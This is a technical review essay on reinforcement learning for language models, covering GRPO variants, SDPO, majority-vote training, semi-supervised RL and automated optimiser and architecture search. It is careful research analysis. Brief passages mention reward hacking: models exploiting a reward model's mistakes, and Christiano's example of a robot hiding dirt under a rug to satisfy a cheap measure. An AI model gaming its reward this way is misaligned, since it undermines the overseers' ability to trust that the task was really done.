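DAPO fixed several weaknesses of GRPO. *AgentMath* (2025) adopts two of its changes and explains that dropping the drift penalty encourages exploration, and that looser clipping helps the model learn unlikely but important tokens. With a 20% clipping limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, even if it starts the only correct solution. The drift penalty had also discouraged models from exploiting a reward model's mistakes, which is less of a concern when a program checks the answers.

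DAPO also requires each group to contain at least one right and one wrong answer, because the model learns nothing from comparing answers that are all right or all wrong, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) notes. GRPO gave every answer the same weight regardless of length, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counted a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. Most libraries for this kind of training now average over tokens instead, according to *PrAg-PO* (2026).

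Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, so one of the four answers above would get 0.75 and the other three would get −0.25 each. GSPO compares the old and new probabilities of the whole answer, because the reward is for the whole answer. Researchers at the Chinese company MiniMax developed CISPO after noticing that clipping stopped the model from learning from rare tokens such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a correction. CISPO limits how much these tokens count but still lets the model learn from them. There are many other variants. For example, *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) makes updates less sensitive to a few extreme tokens.

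### Learning from a failed attempt

All these rules give every token in an answer the same advantage, so a wrong answer with nine good steps and one mistake lowers the probability of all ten. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method called SDPO that finds the mistake. After a failed attempt, the model sees feedback f, such as an error message or a correct answer from the same group. It doesn't write a new answer. Instead, it recalculates how likely each token of the old one should have been. The advantage of token y after question x is

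A = log[π(y|x, f)/π(y|x)]

where π is the model's probability, given the earlier tokens. If a token had a probability of 0.6 before the feedback and 0.1 after it, its advantage is log(1/6) ≈ −1.79. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get zero.

Hübotter's group compared SDPO with a version of GRPO that already included several of the improvements above. They tuned both methods and gave each run five hours on four GPUs. On science questions and tool use, SDPO reached an average accuracy of 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. The difference varied a lot. With one model, SDPO was 23 points ahead in chemistry, while GRPO was three points ahead in biology. On programming problems with error messages, SDPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many answers. Since SDPO adds little computation per answer, this is probably close to a fourfold compute-equivalent gain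 on those problems.

SDPO works less well when the model rarely succeeds. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that performance drops substantially when the model gets only one attempt per question, so that if it fails, it has no successful attempt to learn from.

### Cheaper attention for long answers

Ordinary attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so an answer of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons per attention operation. Doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons, and reinforcement learning requires many long answers to every question. This gives developers a strong reason to look for a design that needs less computation.

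MiniMax gave this reason for the architecture of its M1 model. Seven of every eight attention layers in M1 use linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size, somewhat like an LSTM. MiniMax estimated that M1 needs about a quarter as many operations as R1 to generate 100,000 tokens. But it had already used the same design in a model that it released a few days before R1 and promoted for reading long documents. The Kimi Linear paper also gives reinforcement learning and long tasks as reasons for its design.

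DeepSeek's sparse attention selects at most 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one. In an answer of 32,768 tokens, this cuts the main comparisons between tokens to about an eighth, though the selection step, which uses less compute, still scans all the earlier text. DeepSeek presented it mainly as a way to process long texts with less compute. In February 2025, its researchers had listed in-depth reasoning as one of several reasons for a related design.

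Developers cite long reasoning as a reason for changing architectures, usually alongside long documents or agents that work for hours. The resulting designs are the best evidence here that advances in learning algorithms lead to better architectures. However, MiniMax returned to ordinary attention for its next model, M2, because it found that kinds needing less compute did worse on complex reasoning. Linear attention dates from 2020, so the demand for long reasoning did more to spread the idea than to produce it.

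### Updating a model while it writes

Generating answers is slow because the model writes one token at a time. In a simple system, the chips that update the weights sit idle until the longest answer is finished, and then the chips that generate answers wait for the new weights. PipelineRL keeps both groups busy by loading new weights into the generating chips whenever an update is ready, even in the middle of an answer. The beginning of an answer may therefore come from an older version of the model than the end. To limit this gap, the updating chips pause when they get a set number of steps ahead.

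Using separate software for generation and training creates another problem, because the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. If the generation software gives a token a probability of 0.010 and the training software gives it 0.012, the ratio is 1.2, as if training had already raised the token's probability by 20%. MiniMax reduced this mismatch by calculating the last layer with 32-bit numbers.

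### Ceilings and speed

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested many of these changes in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems and measured its success rate on 1,000 problems that they had set aside. They fitted this curve to the results of each run:

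R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the compute used, and A is the ceiling the success rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. If R₀ is 0.3, A is 0.6 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours, the model reaches 0.45 after 2,000 GPU-hours. After 8,000 GPU-hours, it reaches 0.54 if B is 1 and 0.58 if B is 2.

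The fits predicted later results well. For the largest run, a curve based on the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000 hours. Researchers can therefore use short runs to see whether a change raises the performance ceiling or only helps the model reach it sooner. People often confuse these two goals, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

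| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO | Much higher | Faster with CISPO |
| 32-bit numbers in the last layer | Up from 0.52 to 0.61 | No clear gain |
| Leaving out questions the model has mastered | Higher | Little information |
| Longer answers | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| New weights in the middle of an answer | About the same | Much faster |
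| Different ways of scaling advantages | About the same | About the same |

Above the old method's ceiling, the compute-equivalent gain is undefined.

The individual changes matter less in combination than they appear to in the table. Khatri and colleagues also combined the best choices into one recipe and then reversed them one at a time. Most reversals hardly affected the ceiling. Going back to DAPO, for example, gave a similar ceiling and only reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77. Several of the changes seem to fix the same instability, so each matters less once the others are in place. The Transformer's components overlapped in much the same way.

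None of the choices in the study was a new optimiser or a new kind of attention. A mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. But it had far more weights and was pre-trained differently, so the result is only weak evidence about the value of its architecture.

### A tenfold gain from reasoning

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg (August 2025), estimates the overall gain from early reasoning models. Ho and Berg fitted a curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models at different amounts of pre-training compute, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a test of graduate-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimates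 ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

A gain of this size is rare. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and only once in a while 10x. This gain is slightly larger than the 7.2x that Ho's earlier study gave for the Transformer, but far smaller than the 352x in Gundlach's reconstruction at large scale.

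Part of the gain comes from using more compute for each answer. Ho and Berg compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude and concluded that training and longer thinking contributed about equally, which would make each worth roughly 3x. Longer thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text. Their estimate relies on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and it doesn't account for other improvements made at the same time. The 10x is a direct gain from the new learning algorithm, not a follow-on gain.

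### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the trend on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score; the research group METR's measure of the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time; a combination of several mathematics tests; and WeirdML, which tests whether models can solve unusual machine-learning problems by writing code. The first three showed strong evidence of an acceleration. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted later results best, and the reasoning line rose two to three times as fast. Some other curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

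In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the index was rising by 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 points a year for the best other models. When o1 was released, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for other models, equal to about nine months of progress at the other models' rate. The data therefore fit both a jump and a lasting acceleration.

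The timing is less clear. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, placed the change in the index in April 2024, five months before o1, and a change in METR's measure in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the index's growth at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after, and warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. If the acceleration began in April, reasoning models can't have started it, but that date is imprecise because it rests on a few record-setting models.

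The faster trend has continued. The September analysis projected a score of about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in Epoch's newsletter of 11 November, at the top of that range. Some of the difference from the central projection may come from recalculating the index, because GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 in September, when Lee wrote *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, to 169 in the November newsletter. A high score on the index also doesn't mean that a model can do a whole job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model did Epoch's own work tasks to the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

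### More compute and new tasks

More compute can accelerate capabilities even without better methods. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training, which left a lot of room for growth. Khatri's group cites a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to its successor o3, and a similar increase between two versions of xAI's Grok. Such growth can't last long, because two tenfold increases from 3.75% would bring reinforcement learning to 3.75 times the pre-training compute. Progress may slow once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute.

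New training tasks are another likely cause of recent progress. Developers now buy and build large numbers of reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks paired with programs that check the results. Ho wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions of dollars on data, including such environments. He thought better data was more likely to explain the previous year's progress than designs whose benefits grow with compute.

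The pattern across benchmarks fits his view. The three measures on which progress sped up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers and developers have worked hardest. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers probably haven't trained for much. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration.

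### Abilities the base model already had

Reinforcement learning may also make a model more reliable at things it can already do. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training could raise its success rate on the first attempt from 1% to 60% without giving it any new ability. Comparing success on one attempt with success in many attempts can help distinguish new abilities from greater reliability.

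In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two models before and after reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, training raised the success rate on one attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, however, one model improved from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

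The group also compared the strategies in the answers and found that the model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 afterwards. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers followed a strategy missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the original model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster search. A strategy's absence from 16 answers doesn't prove that it was new to the model, because a strategy that the model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers in 44% of cases.

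Each model trained on about 1.6 million of its own answers, compared with about 5.3 million for R1-Zero, so the experiment can't rule out that longer training teaches new abilities. But Cheng and colleagues make a good case that much of the early gain comes from choosing better among existing strategies. If so, reasoning training depends heavily on what the model learned in pre-training. That would give developers another reason to improve their pre-training optimisers and architectures, even though reasoning training has so far produced few new ones.

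## Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

Checkable rewards help only where someone already has the answer or can quickly test one. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which appears in the claim alongside inverse reinforcement learning, is for tasks where a good reward exists but takes too much work to compute every time. It has never had a breakthrough under that name. From 2017, reward models took over most of its purpose. The original problem returned in 2025, when researchers used existing optimisers and networks to train language models on questions without supplied answers.

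### Making expensive judgement affordable

In a 2016 essay, Paul Christiano described a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its reward in labelled episodes but not in unlabelled ones, and is scored on the rewards from both. The labelled episodes can be a random sample, or the agent can choose when to request the reward, in which case it should learn fast from few requests.

Christiano wanted this so that careful human judgement could serve as the reward. Suppose judging an episode costs ten times as much as running it. Judging every episode makes training 11 times as expensive as running the agent alone, while judging one in 100 adds only 10%. Developers who can't afford good judgement have to use a cheap measure instead, which agents learn to exploit. A cleaning robot rewarded when no dirt is visible may hide the mess under a rug. If a person sometimes inspects the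 room thoroughly, the robot can learn when visible dirt is a good guide to the inspector's verdict.

In *AI alignment topics*, a list of research he hoped to see funded, Christiano asks how few reward labels training needs. The funding was for work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general, so he was hardly proposing this as a way to speed up the whole field.

An agent can always ignore the unlabelled episodes, but then it learns very slowly. Christiano's most direct suggestion was to train a network to predict the reward and use its predictions wherever the real reward is missing. The agent could also ask for the reward in the cases that would improve those predictions most. Episodes without a reward still show what each action leads to, which can improve the agent's model of its environment. These methods all concern the training signal and don't require a new optimiser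 or architecture.

### Learning from its own successes

*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) presented the first algorithm for the problem. In the paper's version, the reward is available in some settings but not others. For example, a robot might get rewards in a laboratory full of sensors and then have to work in ordinary homes.

Their method, S3G, starts with ordinary reinforcement learning in the settings with rewards. It records successful behaviour there and treats the recordings as demonstrations. The agent then practises in the other settings, where a second network learns a reward R by maximising

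average of R(τ) over the demonstrations − log Σ exp(R(τ))/q(τ)

Here τ is one attempt at the task, the sum covers both demonstrations and new attempts, and q(τ) is the probability of the attempt under the policy that produced it. The first term raises the reward for behaviour like the demonstrations, and the second lowers it for everything else. The method alternates between updating the reward and training the agent on it. This is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, except that the demonstrations are the agent's own earlier successes instead of a human expert's.

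Finn's group compared S3G with ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a simpler method called reward regression, which learns to predict the reward only from the settings where it is available. They also trained an agent that could see the true reward in the harder settings. The success rates on three simulated tasks were:

| Task | What was harder without rewards | Ordinary RL | Reward regression | S3G | True reward available |
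|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering round an obstacle | Obstacle 2.5 times as high | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Reaching with a two-part arm | Arm up to 100 times as heavy | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jumping over a wall | Wall 2.5 times as high | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

In a fourth task, the arm had to find its target in a camera image. S3G succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

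S3G made two to six times as many attempts as ordinary reinforcement learning, although the extra ones came without rewards, so the two did not have equal data. Reward regression is a fairer baseline because it had about as much practice as S3G. S3G was far ahead of it on the first two tasks, but its six-point lead in jumping could be chance, since each result is an average of only three runs.

Oddly, S3G also beat the agent with the true reward on two tasks. Finn and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave better guidance along the way. Another likely reason is that S3G practised more. On the obstacle task, it made 550 attempts and the other agent made 250.

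The networks that chose the actions were small even for 2016, with two hidden layers of 40 units on the tasks without a camera. The method for improving the policy already existed. Finn's group had a new training signal and didn't need to redesign anything else.

### What became of the idea

Some researchers applied the idea to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from recordings and can't practise. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a simple way to use unlabelled recordings. People label the reward at each moment of some demonstrations, and the program sets the reward to zero everywhere else. Those zeros are wrong whenever an unlabelled attempt succeeds, but if most of the attempts fail, the reward network still gets many roughly correct examples.

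Reward models had a much larger effect. The 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues fits the 2016 definition closely, because people judge only a small part of the agent's behaviour and a network estimates the reward for the rest. It also had the same purpose, to make human oversight practical by reducing how much was needed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) then proposed a research programme based on learning a reward from users' feedback and training an agent on it.

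Pre-training also seems to have partly replaced unlabelled episodes. An agent with no prior training needs these episodes to learn which signs go with a high reward. A language model has already learned from ordinary text what a polite or well-organised answer looks like, so a reward model built from it needs fewer judgements. But pre-training can't be the whole explanation, because the 2017 agents learned from little feedback without it. The reward model was the main replacement for semi-supervised reinforcement learning, and pre-training later made it more useful.

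No breakthrough is known as "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", partly because reward models, which could be counted as its success, go by a different name. But counting them would add little support to the claim that a breakthrough in learning algorithms would speed up progress in optimisers and architectures, because developers combined reward models with existing optimisers and nearly unchanged networks.

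### Letting the model vote

In mathematics, a missing answer is a more obvious problem than an expensive judge. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, April 2025) replaced the answer with a vote. The model writes 64 answers to a question, and a program treats the most common final answer as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, and the model trains on 32 of the 64 with GRPO. This is the extreme case of Christiano's problem, in which no episodes are labelled.

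Zuo's group applied the method to each test's questions without using the answers. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

At the start of training, the majority vote was right on only 37% of the AIME questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that, even when the majority answer was wrong, most of them differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo's group considers this an important reason why the method works.

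Training can reinforce a wrong answer even when most of the rewards are correct, so the 92% is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose ten answers are all wrong, and three are rewarded because they agree. Seven of the ten rewards are correct, but GRPO gives the three an advantage of 1.53 and the other seven −0.65, which makes the wrong answer they share more likely. With true rewards, all ten advantages would be 0 and the question would have no effect on training.

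### Why wrong votes can still help

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a better explanation, based on the whole batch. Each update sums the gradients from many questions and changes weights they all share. At practical batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote does serious harm only if the errors on many questions push the weights in the same direction.

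If the errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel. With four times as many questions, the useful part of the gradient grows about fourfold, while the combined error only about doubles. Wilson's group measured this by scoring the same answers with different rewards. In the table, 1 means that a reward moves the model in the same average direction as the true reward. Sampling noise can push the estimate slightly above 1.

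| Reward | Share of wrong rewards | Agreement with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True reward, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True reward, about 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True reward, about 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

Flipping labels by length means marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct. These errors add up because they all teach the model to be brief.

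Good agreement at each update didn't lead to equally good models. Wilson and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights for 20 updates with each reward. On MATH-500, the vote improved the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from true rewards, but mostly by making the model give its usual answer more reliably. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with the vote, while true rewards raised it to 84.5%.

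Some of the gains may have little to do with correct rewards. Wilson's group warns that Qwen models, which most of these experiments use, improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Zuo's results hint at how this could happen. Before training, a small Qwen model wrote an average of 2,339 tokens on the easiest MATH-500 problems and solved 26% of them. Afterwards it wrote 624 tokens and solved 71%. It probably learned, in part, to finish its answer and stop, which it might also have learned from a much worse reward. The method also helped Llama and Mistral models on MATH-500, so the gains can't be only a peculiarity of Qwen.

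### Rise and collapse

Training on votes eventually makes models worse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that the vote matched true rewards at first, but accuracy then fell while the model's answers agreed with each other more and more. Even with the most stable settings found, this collapse came after about 1,000 updates.

Their mathematics shows why. If the majority answer has probability p, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current model, the best response to the vote changes p to

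p′ = p·e^(1/β)/(p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates are smaller, but they also favour the majority answer whether it is right or wrong. When the group trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using a related reward for confidence, only three answers switched between right and wrong.

Other rewards based on confidence fail in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer leads to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token leads to repetition. Small sets of questions are safer, which may be why Zuo's method worked on the AIME's 30 problems.

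*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates cases where the model's most probable answer is wrong from cases where a small sample happens to produce a different majority. Collecting more votes helps only in the second case. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, instead give more weight to answers whose reasoning steps the model was confident about, but that confidence can be misplaced.

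### A few answers go a long way

With some labelled questions added, the problem again fits Christiano's definition. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 questions with answers and 3,000 without. Training on both sets together improved accuracy by only 0.6 points over training on the labelled questions alone, so they looked for unlabelled questions with trustworthy votes.

For each question, TraPO records how the model's pass rate changes during training. If a question has no labelled answer, TraPO instead uses the share of responses that agree with the majority answer. It then keeps the unlabelled questions whose curves are similar in shape to the average curve for labelled questions. If the labelled average goes from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6, a question that goes from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3 has a similarity of 1. A question that stays at 0.9 has a similarity of 0.93, so the model's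 early certainty slightly lowers the question's score.

TraPO averaged 42.6% on six mathematics tests. The best method that trained without any answers scored 38.3% using 45,000 questions, below the roughly 39.4% from training on 1,000 labelled questions alone. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled questions, TraPO beat training on 45,000 labelled ones.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied the version in which the learner chooses which questions to have answered. Their method selects those for which the true reward is predicted to change the advantages most. Suppose that two of four responses to a question agree on a wrong answer. If one of the others is right, the true advantages differ from the voted ones by a distance of 3.55. If all four are wrong, the distance is only 2, so the correct answer is more useful in the first case. With answers to 20%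 of the questions, the method consistently beat voting alone and came much closer to the results of training with every answer.

*Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) is closer to Christiano's first suggestion. A small classifier learns from a few labelled questions to recognise correct solutions, then selects the model's solutions to unlabelled questions as further training examples.

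### Why no new optimisers followed

None of these methods introduced a new optimiser or model architecture. Zuo's group used the AdamW optimiser and got very similar results with GRPO, PPO and a third algorithm. They described their method as "not fundamentally different from existing RL algorithms". TraPO adds a filter to GRPO, and the method that requests answers adds two small classifiers.

For the years before 2025, this null result is little evidence about whether breakthroughs lead to better designs, because there was no breakthrough for better designs to follow. It is evidence against semi-supervised reinforcement learning being that breakthrough soon, since the idea had been public for almost a decade. The work since 2025 is a somewhat better test, but fewer than two of the three years have passed.

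The savings so far are also in labels, not compute. Generating 64 answers for a vote takes more compute than generating fewer and checking them against a known answer, so the compute-equivalent gain over training with true rewards could well be below 1.

The measurements by Wilson's group suggest a reason not to expect many follow-on gains here. If votes and true answers produce updates in nearly the same direction, an optimiser that suits one should suit the other, leaving engineers no mismatch to fix. Making rewards easier to obtain would matter more in work where every reward is hard to obtain, such as the design of optimisers and architectures, where testing a new design properly takes a training run.

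## Learning systems that design optimisers and architectures

Researchers have used learning systems to search for better networks since 2016, even though each reward requires a training run. Such searches are the most direct way a breakthrough in learning algorithms could speed up progress in optimisers and architectures, because the new learner would do the design work itself. The searches have produced several designs that people still use, but most gains were modest, and some disappeared when other groups tested them. Since 2025, language models have taken over much of this work. They are very good at tuning existing designs, but there is much less evidence that they can invent new ones.

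### Architecture search

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained one network to design others. A recurrent network called the controller writes a description of an image classifier one choice at a time, such as the height, width and number of the filters in each layer. A program builds the classifier, trains it on CIFAR-10 photographs and tests it on images held back from training. The result determines a reward R, and the controller's weights θ move in the direction

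(R − b) · Σ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ)

where aₜ is the controller's choice at step t and b is an average of recent rewards. If recent classifiers earned 0.90 and a new one earns 0.92, then R − b is 0.02 and every choice in the new description becomes slightly more likely. A classifier that earns 0.87 makes its choices less likely.

This update rule dates from 1992, so the novelty was in the task and the amount of compute. The search trained 12,800 classifiers and used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or about 22,400 GPU-days. Its best design got 3.65% of the test photographs wrong, compared with 3.74% for the best similar network that people had designed, a difference of nine photographs out of 10,000.

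A year later, Zoph, Le and two colleagues searched for a small block of layers instead of a whole network. They searched using CIFAR-10, then stacked many copies of the block to classify the larger photographs in ImageNet. The resulting network, NASNet, beat the best human design by 1.2 percentage points in accuracy with 28% fewer operations. The search took about a tenth as many GPU-days as the earlier one, though it used faster GPUs.

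It is hard to know how much of this success came from reinforcement learning. People had decided which operations a block could contain and how copies of the block fitted together, so even a poor search might have found a good network. In 2018, another Google group did at least as well on the same set of possible blocks with an evolutionary search, which mutates good designs and discards bad ones.

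Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar went further in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) by choosing designs at random. To save compute, they had all the candidates share the weights of one large network. On CIFAR-10, random search had an average error of 2.85%, compared with 2.76% for DARTS, one of the best search methods of the time. On a standard language-modelling test, it did slightly better than DARTS. Li and Talwalkar did not repeat Zoph and Le's original search, which few groups could have afforded, but their results suggest that the choice of search space mattered more than the learner.

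Some of the designs spread anyway. In 2017, Zoph, Le and a colleague used a similar search to find the activation function Swish, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid of that input. Swish is now part of SwiGLU, the activation function in many large language models. SwiGLU saved a factor of 1.17 in Gundlach's ablations, but it includes a gate that people designed, so only part of that saving can come from the search. Other researchers had already published essentially the same function as Swish, in one case for reinforcement learning agents. Automated search also produced the base version of EfficientNet, the image network with the 44-fold saving over AlexNet, though people worked out the rule for enlarging it.

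### Optimisers found by machine

VeLO, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, replaces the optimiser's formula with small neural networks. These receive information such as the gradients, their running averages and the fraction of training still to come, and output the change to each weight. To train VeLO, the researchers used it on a huge variety of small tasks and adjusted it to lower the loss on them. This took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). On about half of a set of 83 tasks, VeLO was more than four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate.

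Fady Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO on a standard industry benchmark in 2023 and found that it was not faster than its competitors and did not reliably find better solutions. It also had a setting that needed adjusting for each problem, although its selling point was that it needed no tuning. VeLO's developers had already reported that it did poorly on models much larger than the ones it had learned from.

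Lion, from 2023, is a formula that people can read. Another Google group started with the code of AdamW and let an evolutionary search alter it line by line, keeping the versions that trained small networks well. After simplification by hand, the result was

c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)
m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

where m is a running average of the gradient g, and λ sets how strongly the rule pulls each weight w towards zero. The sign is either +1 or −1, so apart from that pull, every weight moves by exactly η. Lion stores one running average where Adam stores two.

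The group reported that Lion reduced training compute by a factor of up to 2.3 for diffusion models and up to five for one large image dataset. In the language-model tests by Wen, Hall and colleagues, Lion only roughly matched AdamW, and Muon, which people designed, outperformed Lion. Lion's memory saving therefore carries over to other settings much better than its speed.

### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

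A learning system can also search for learning algorithms. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had many agents play games while a second network, the meta-network, determined what the agents learned from their experience. The meta-network takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets for the agent to match. Some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so training can make them represent whatever quantities are useful. The program then calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' later rewards, and adjusts it to increase those rewards.

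The rule discovered on 57 Atari games had an average score of 13.86 on those games, after excluding the top and bottom quarters of scores, on a scale where 1 is human level. It beat the best rules people had designed, including the one used by MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. It also did better than earlier methods on 16 games that were not used in the search. DeepMind ran these tests itself, but those 16 games are a much stronger test than the 57 used to develop the rule.

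This improvement to a learning algorithm is one of the most impressive results of automated search. Most of the improvements that people made to Atari agents by hand were also to the learning algorithm.

### Language models that rewrite code

Older searches could only combine parts that people had listed, whereas a language model can change any line of a program and has been trained on much of the published research. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, gives Gemini models some of the best programs found so far, prompts them for changes, runs the new versions and keeps the ones that score well. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs.

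AlphaEvolve also sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The network and the optimiser stayed the same, and the chips did the same operations faster. Such gains tend to be specific to the hardware and matrix sizes involved.

In Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, an agent edits the training code of a small language model, including its optimiser and architecture. It trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the loss on unseen text falls. Karpathy let an agent tune nanochat in a similar way for about two days. Of roughly 700 changes it tried, about 20 helped. He then applied them to a model with twice as many layers, where they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a speedup of 1.12 times. Several of the changes corrected oversights, such as a missing scaling factor in the attention layers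 and poor settings for AdamW.

*Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes OPAL, a system that uses Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent to monitor a single training run and rewrite the optimiser's code as the run proceeds. It can give different groups of weights different update rules, or react to a sudden rise in the loss. It starts each run with nothing learned from earlier ones.

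Bai's group tested OPAL on tasks without a carefully tuned recipe. They trained a model from the NanoGPT speedrun on Chinese, Thai or Kyrgyz text, or on the usual English text with a quarter of the usual batch size. OPAL matched or beat the best of five recipes from the speedrun's leaderboard in every case. On an image generator, LightningDiT-XL/1, it improved the guided FID from 2.18 to 1.83.

A test on Amharic text suggests where much of the gain comes from. The table gives the number of bits the model needs to encode a sentence, so lower is better:

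| Training recipe | Bits per sentence |
|---|---|
| Published recipe | 83.48 |
| OPAL, starting from the published recipe | 81.11 |
| Published recipe with the best learning rate from a sweep | 80.89 |
| OPAL, starting from that improved recipe | 80.73 |

Trying several learning rates improved results more than the agent did, and with a good learning rate, the agent improved them by only a further 0.16 bits. OPAL still has a practical advantage, because it needs one training run and a sweep needs several. But most of its gain here came from correcting a badly chosen learning rate. People rarely tune the optimiser of an image generator, so the FID gains could also come mostly from correcting poor settings.

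OPAL's method works in many settings, but it designs each optimiser for a single run, so someone who trains the next model has to use the agent again. By contrast, anyone can copy Swish, Lion or the changes to nanochat.

In November 2026, the company doubleAI extended the idea to architecture. Its *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that examines a network during training, looks for things the network fails to learn, and inserts short programs as extra layers. One experiment used a Transformer that could carry out classical algorithms on the input sizes in its training data, but often failed on sizes in between. Training it for twice as long didn't help, but the extra layers raised its accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the agent and the network being modified, and its score on two mathematics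 contests from 2026 rose from 64% to 71%.

The first result is less surprising than it may seem, since an exact program is ideal for sorting or arithmetic on inputs of any length. It is weak evidence about tasks that nobody can write as a short program. The DeepSeek result is more relevant to language models in general, though seven points on two contests is narrow evidence.

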